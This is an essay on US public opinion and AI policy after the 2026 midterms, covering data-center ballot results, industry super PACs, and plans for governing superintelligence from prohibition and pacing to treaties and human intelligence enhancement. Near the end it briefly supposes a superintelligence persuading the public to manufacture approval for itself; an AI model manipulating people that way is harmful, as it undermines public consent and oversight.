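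Political groups can easily inflate their win rates by backing likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that advertised a success rate of about 92%. All 74 of the clear or likely favorites it backed won, but its candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races. AI groups also mostly avoided close contests. The Intercept calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

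The June Democratic primary, which the New York legislator Alex Bores lost, is a better test because party can't explain the result. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. The industry can say it beat its chosen target, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, the cause the industry was trying to discourage.

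Advertising is weaker evidence than advocates suggest. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads on holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The group argued that campaigns test their messages carefully, so this many Democrats must have found a winning one. But it published the count before election day, and the ads show only what strategists believed would work. Most of them also linked technology to living costs or corruption rather than to the dangers of advanced AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that after the vote, the advocacy group Climate Power promoted an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. But a party can have such a lead even if the issue changes very few votes.

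### Votes on data centers

Voters nearly always chose to limit data centers when the question was on a local ballot. The side favoring limits won 40 of 41 contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Lundry counts 46 of 47, with restrictions winning 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, around 80% voted to overturn the council's rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

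These towns weren't a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry. But in the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters nationally, including 62% of Republicans, also opposed a data center in their own community.

Opposition was strongest when voters could picture what they were rejecting. Restrictions averaged 76% support where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't. Procedural rules that never mentioned data centers averaged 51%. Opposition was also higher when the data center would be nearby. New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town.

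Superintelligence is at the abstract end of this scale, since people can't see it at a building site as they can a data center. The worry voters named most often about data centers was higher electricity bills (23%), ahead of harms from AI (15%). So the local results, though strong evidence about data centers, are weak evidence about a ban on superintelligence. They could still slow AI down. After the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect temporary halts that might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

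The Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo took the shifts as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen either campaign's polling.

### From the election to a law

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI hadn't decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. One of his reasons is that legislators will be less afraid of the industry's money after it failed in South Carolina. They could be less afraid even if the money failed mainly because of the swing to the Democrats, since their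 fear depends on what they believe about the failure.

Passing a bill is harder if President Trump objects. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 House Republicans to vote against their own president on an issue that almost none of their voters ranked first.

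## Which transition plans public opinion would allow

Public opinion can keep voters or legislators from adopting a transition plan, or lead them to reverse it later. The US Congress expanded Medicare, the health program for older people, in 1988 and repealed most of the expansion in 1989 because many beneficiaries objected to paying for it. A plan's backers may also go ahead without asking the public, in secret or under powers they already have. Congress paid for the atomic bomb although hardly any of its members knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

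A plan can get past one of these limits and fail at another. For example, a frightened legislature might ban superintelligence within a month of an accident, then lift the ban four years later when the fear has faded. Most polls measure only whether people like a plan today, so they are much better evidence about whether it would be adopted than about whether it would later be reversed.

### Prohibition until the public agrees

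More than 50,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. They want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Hardin quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed it, as saying that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the requirement for public buy-in. Under that requirement, the prohibition would continue even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, as long as most people still didn't want it.

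The prohibition's scope isn't entirely clear. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, while the preamble, which thezvi reprinted, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that outperformed everyone at mathematics, programming and medicine but couldn't manage a hotel might count under the press release but not under the preamble.

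The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults gives a rough idea of whether the public would ever agree to lift the prohibition. If scientists reached a consensus and everyone except the 30% who said "never" then accepted superintelligence, support would be 70%. If half of the 34% who wanted proof of safety didn't believe the scientists, support would be 53%. Both are majorities, but it is unclear whether either would count as strong, or which countries' voters would have to agree. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was OK and said that the institute had, but its poll covered only Americans.

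A ban could probably pass if the only alternative were no regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, most voters chose a ban over no regulation, but most also chose guardrails over a ban. Supporters of a ban therefore need Congress not to be considering a serious licensing bill at the same time, and they can't count on that.

Nobody has measured how long support for a prohibition would last. A prohibition would immediately hurt shareholders, AI workers and perhaps patients, while its main benefit, preventing a disaster, would be hard to see. After five years without a disaster, some voters would conclude that the danger had never been real, so the prohibition's success might make it harder to defend.

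### Slower development and capability limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI down without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He proposes a law with five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
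- They would also have to put their models through tests and audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help.
- Government would have a role in pacing the most advanced work, including the power to block risky training.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting this law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

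The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company trained a leading model every four months and couldn't start on the next one without using it, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models.

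Critics who want a halt to AI development consider the slowdown Dario Amodei has offered trivial. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

Public opinion is very favorable to the general idea. Americans prefer slowing down to stopping, and large majorities want independent reviews and a government that can block a release. But no pollster seems to have asked about waiting periods, and a voter who says "slow down" could mean 14 days or 14 years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began this campaign, promised that progress "will still seem fast". If he is right, many voters may not notice the slowdown and would keep asking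 for further slowing.

The immediate obstacle is getting the proposals enacted. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic, and few Americans believe that AI companies' ideas for regulation are meant to protect the public. Once enacted, I expect a law like this would be more likely to survive than a prohibition, since hardly anyone would lose a job or a product over a 60-day wait. The most likely cause of a reversal is news that a rival country had pulled ahead.

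OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

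They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the *i*th word that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would score 4, and a better model would score lower. Few voters could judge whether a limit of 4 was safer than one of 3.5. In practice, they would be deciding whether to trust whoever set the limit, and Americans don't much trust AI companies to set it.

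Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits on AI as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, so a successful program of human enhancement could justify more powerful AI. No published poll has included a question about a limit of this kind. In the closest result, most people want developers to demonstrate control before building AI that is smarter than humans. That is consistent with support for the safeguards, but it is weak evidence of what people think about a limit that changes over time.

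### An international regime

Plans for an international regime range from a hotline to a global halt. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments set up in September. Altman told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. A 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, goes much further. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power used in training and monitored large collections of AI chips.

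In the seven-country experiment, only Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference, so public opinion doesn't rule out a treaty. But the preferences were weak, and the proposals were about ordinary AI. Surveys also haven't asked about inspection, the most contentious part of a strict treaty. An American who supports international rules might still object to Chinese inspectors in a Virginia data center.

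In the United States, a treaty is hard to adopt and easy to leave. Ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. A president can withdraw without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A regime that had to last for decades would therefore need the support of presidents from both parties, which is a much stronger requirement than a majority in one poll.

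### A project led by one state or a few companies

The closest thing to an official American plan relies on a few companies to carry it out. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

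Strong evidence from several pollsters shows that Americans dislike leaving AI to the companies. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that even Altman has warned against concentrating AI power among a few. But building superintelligence is legal, so the companies can continue without a vote, while opponents have to pass a law to stop them. Leaving AI to the companies is the plan most likely to go ahead without public consent.

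Complete secrecy would be difficult, because data centers need land and electricity. Voters who reject a data center over their electricity bills can slow an AI project they have never heard of. But a government could still hide the project's purpose, because people can't tell what a data center is computing by looking at it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most of them didn't know what they were making.

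Public attitudes to a project owned by one government are largely unknown. People who want their government to have the final say over companies might welcome it or be horrified by it, and foreigners would have no vote on it.

### Handing decisions to AI

Hardly anyone with influence openly proposes to let AI govern. The closest argument is about speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress could force societies to make major decisions much faster than their institutions can, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals people intend, could solve some of these problems, but people couldn't simply leave others to it, such as agreeing to share power. Altman has warned against surrendering decision-making power to advanced systems, according to Free Press Journal's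 *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*.

A proposal to replace politicians with AI would almost certainly fail today. König's German survey and the Collective Intelligence Project's results are both evidence for this. The polls that found more support had combined AI rule with complaints about politicians.

AI could still take over government decisions gradually. A minister might receive 400 recommendations a day from an AI system, have time to read ten, and sign them all. Voters would have agreed only to an adviser. The surveys don't measure at what point people would say the minister was no longer deciding, and that matters more here than how many people support an "AI government".

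### Making humans smarter first

Some people who want a halt would use the time to make humans smarter. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they propose raising some people's intelligence so that those people can work out how to build an aligned superintelligence.

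Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalizations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. They also call humans "pre-aligned", because even the smartest share everyone else's basic motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that enhancement might help even if these researchers fail. Smarter people might write better treaties and laws, and they might advance medicine so quickly that there would be less reason to hurry toward superhuman AI.

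Yudkowsky and Soares say the proposal can't run alongside AI development, so governments would have to shut down the AI companies first. Enhancement would have to be slow, and the people chosen would have to be visibly altruistic and work in a well-designed institution. Yudkowsky and Soares call this one option among several and are unsure it would work.

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026). In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he aims to create many people with cognitive abilities seven standard deviations above the mean. That would be an IQ of 205, well beyond what any test can reliably measure. If ability follows a bell curve that far out, about eight people alive today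 are at least six standard deviations above the mean, and there is roughly a 1% chance that even one person is at seven.

*FAQ*, an essay on whether the technology would arrive too late, argues that the best route is probably germline engineering, which changes the genes that a child is born with. If doctors created the first such children in 2035, they would be 25 in 2060, and a halt that began in 2027 and lasted until then would have to survive at least eight presidential elections. If, for illustration, each election had a 10% chance of producing a government that ended the halt, the halt would have a 43% chance of lasting. Enhancing adults would be much quicker. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter whose company works on editing many genes at once says such editing is one of the key technologies for adults too.

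A coalition to stop AI would also include people who object to later steps of the plan. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. White evangelicals are among the Americans most opposed to brain chips, and the Catholic Church opposes IVF, which embryo editing would require. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest stopping AI together and arguing later about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidized. That is a sensible way to win a vote. But the plan ends with someone building superintelligence, so the three in ten Americans who never want it built would have helped start a project whose purpose they reject.

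### From legal enhancement to authority over AI

Governments would first have to make cognitive enhancement legal. This looks achievable for adults, since very few Americans in Immordino and colleagues' experiment wanted to prohibit the technology they read about. Enhancing embryos is much less popular. Few people in Pew's international survey approved of changing a baby's genes to raise intelligence, and dozens of countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

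American opinion may be softer than that. In a 2023 study, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans what they would do to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college if they were already using IVF. About 38% said they would probably screen their embryos genetically, and 28% said they would probably edit them. Nobody has asked whether people would accept germline enhancement as a way to make AI safe. Some might if the alternative were extinction, but others would see it as a plan to breed people for a job.

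Someone would then have to decide who gets the enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to go to altruists, whereas Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, wants it to be widely available. He warns that a small group with sole access might escape society's rules or "start morally deviating". Choosing altruists suits methods that enhance adults, because an institute could assess their character. Wide availability suits germline engineering, where parents would decide, and the institute would recruit a generation later from those who had grown up to be brilliant, decent and interested in AI.

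In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen directs critics to essays on "genomic liberty" and "genomic emancipation contra eugenics". Leaving the choice to parents would fit the focus groups' view that nobody should be forced to accept an enhancement, although the child would have no say. Surveys have also measured the fear that only rich people would benefit, which wide access would address. It is unknown whether people would let a committee choose recipients based on their character, or whom they would want on it.

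Proponents are vague about the next step, which would give enhanced people authority over AI. In one version, enhanced people would need no formal power. Benson-Tilsen hopes that today's AI researchers would lose the morale to continue if many people who were obviously smarter and better informed than they are said that building artificial general intelligence was extremely dangerous. In a stronger version, enhanced people would decide when and how to build superintelligence.

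Many people support letting experts decide, but no survey has asked about enhanced experts, and the research on stereotypes gives little reason to expect people to warm to them. The philosopher David Estlund makes a more basic objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008), arguing that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy.

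A government could give away less authority if ordinary people could check the results. When a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, for example, others could verify the proof by computer without following every line. But nobody yet knows how to state "this mind will remain safe when it is far more capable than we are" as a theorem, so legislators would have to take much of such a claim on trust.

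Finally, someone would have to keep enhanced people accountable. The existing polling covers ordinary politicians and companies. Americans overwhelmingly favor term limits for Congress, and most want the government to be able to block a risky AI system. They would presumably want someone to be able to overrule an enhanced researcher too, but we don't know whether they believe anyone could supervise people who can out-argue their supervisors. A government could switch off an implant, but it couldn't remove edited genes from an adult's brain. The safeguards would have to apply to the job instead, for example through short terms, rival teams and a veto held by people without enhancements. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab, but they don't describe an institution that would prevent one.

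I think this plan is most likely to fail before any of these steps, because the halt would end too soon. If voters refused to legalize germline enhancement, a few wealthy parents or one government could still try it in secret. He Jiankui showed that a small team can edit embryos before the public hears about it. But a secret program would create the narrow elite that Benson-Tilsen warns against.

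### Should public opinion decide?

So far I have treated public opinion as a constraint on planners, but some would reply that it changes too easily to count for much. In 1963, letters to Congress were about 15 to 1 against a treaty banning most nuclear tests. President Kennedy campaigned for it, and by September about 80% of Americans were in favor. Letter writers don't represent the whole public, so the real change in opinion was smaller. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters more often adopt the positions of politicians they already like than choose politicians for their positions.

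Public opinion can change, and campaigners for a ban are trying to change it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* gives raising awareness among the general population as the main reason for experts to sign. Leaders also change their tone. As of October 2025, the director of the White House science office had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Thirteen months later, Trump was discussing guardrails with Xi Jinping. A planner who treated the 2025 polls as fixed would have misjudged what was politically possible.

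Majorities can also be wrong about technical risk, so a poll is a poor way to settle a question such as whether a food is toxic. In 2014, 88% of the scientists Pew surveyed in a large American scientific society said that genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This argument is weaker for superintelligence because experts have reached no similar agreement about its risks. Amodei thinks companies can build it safely, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone.

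Other plans have gained support after people tried them. Before a seven-month trial in 2006 of a charge for driving into Stockholm, about a third of the city's residents favored the charge. In a referendum that September, after the trial had ended, 53% voted to bring it back, and later polls put support near 70%. Support for memory implants or for evaluators inside AI companies could grow in the same way. But Stockholm's residents could have voted no and left the charge off. If the critics of superintelligence are right, nobody could run it for seven months and then hold a referendum on whether to keep it. Even if it were safe, a system more persuasive than any politician could create the public approval that its makers then cited.

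A country that waits for public opinion to settle may also find that the decision has already been made elsewhere. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

The opposing argument is that people are entitled to refuse even a small risk. A doctor who is certain that an experimental drug is safe still needs the patient's consent, even if the doctor is right. Whoever builds superintelligence exposes everyone to its risks, so on this view Aguirre's complaint would stand even if the developers turned out to be correct.

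Taken literally, that standard is impossible to meet, because eight billion people will never all agree. If each had a veto, nobody could build superintelligence or ban it. People who are ill haven't consented to a delay either. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Consent on this scale can only mean a decision by institutions that people accept as fair even when they lose the vote, so a poll doesn't count as consent, whichever side it favors.

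I think the case for public consent is stronger on some questions than on others. A Nobel laureate has no better claim than a bus driver to decide how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking for faster cures, or who should hold the resulting power. But whether a particular test would detect a deceptive model is a technical question, which the public can reasonably delegate. Public opinion can change, which seems to me a reason to ask more carefully rather than not to ask. Sweden, for example, can amend its constitution only if parliament passes the same text twice with a general election in between. A similar rule for lifting a ban on superintelligence would give short-lived support time to fade and opponents time to organize. It could also take up to four years, and it would bind only the country that adopted it.
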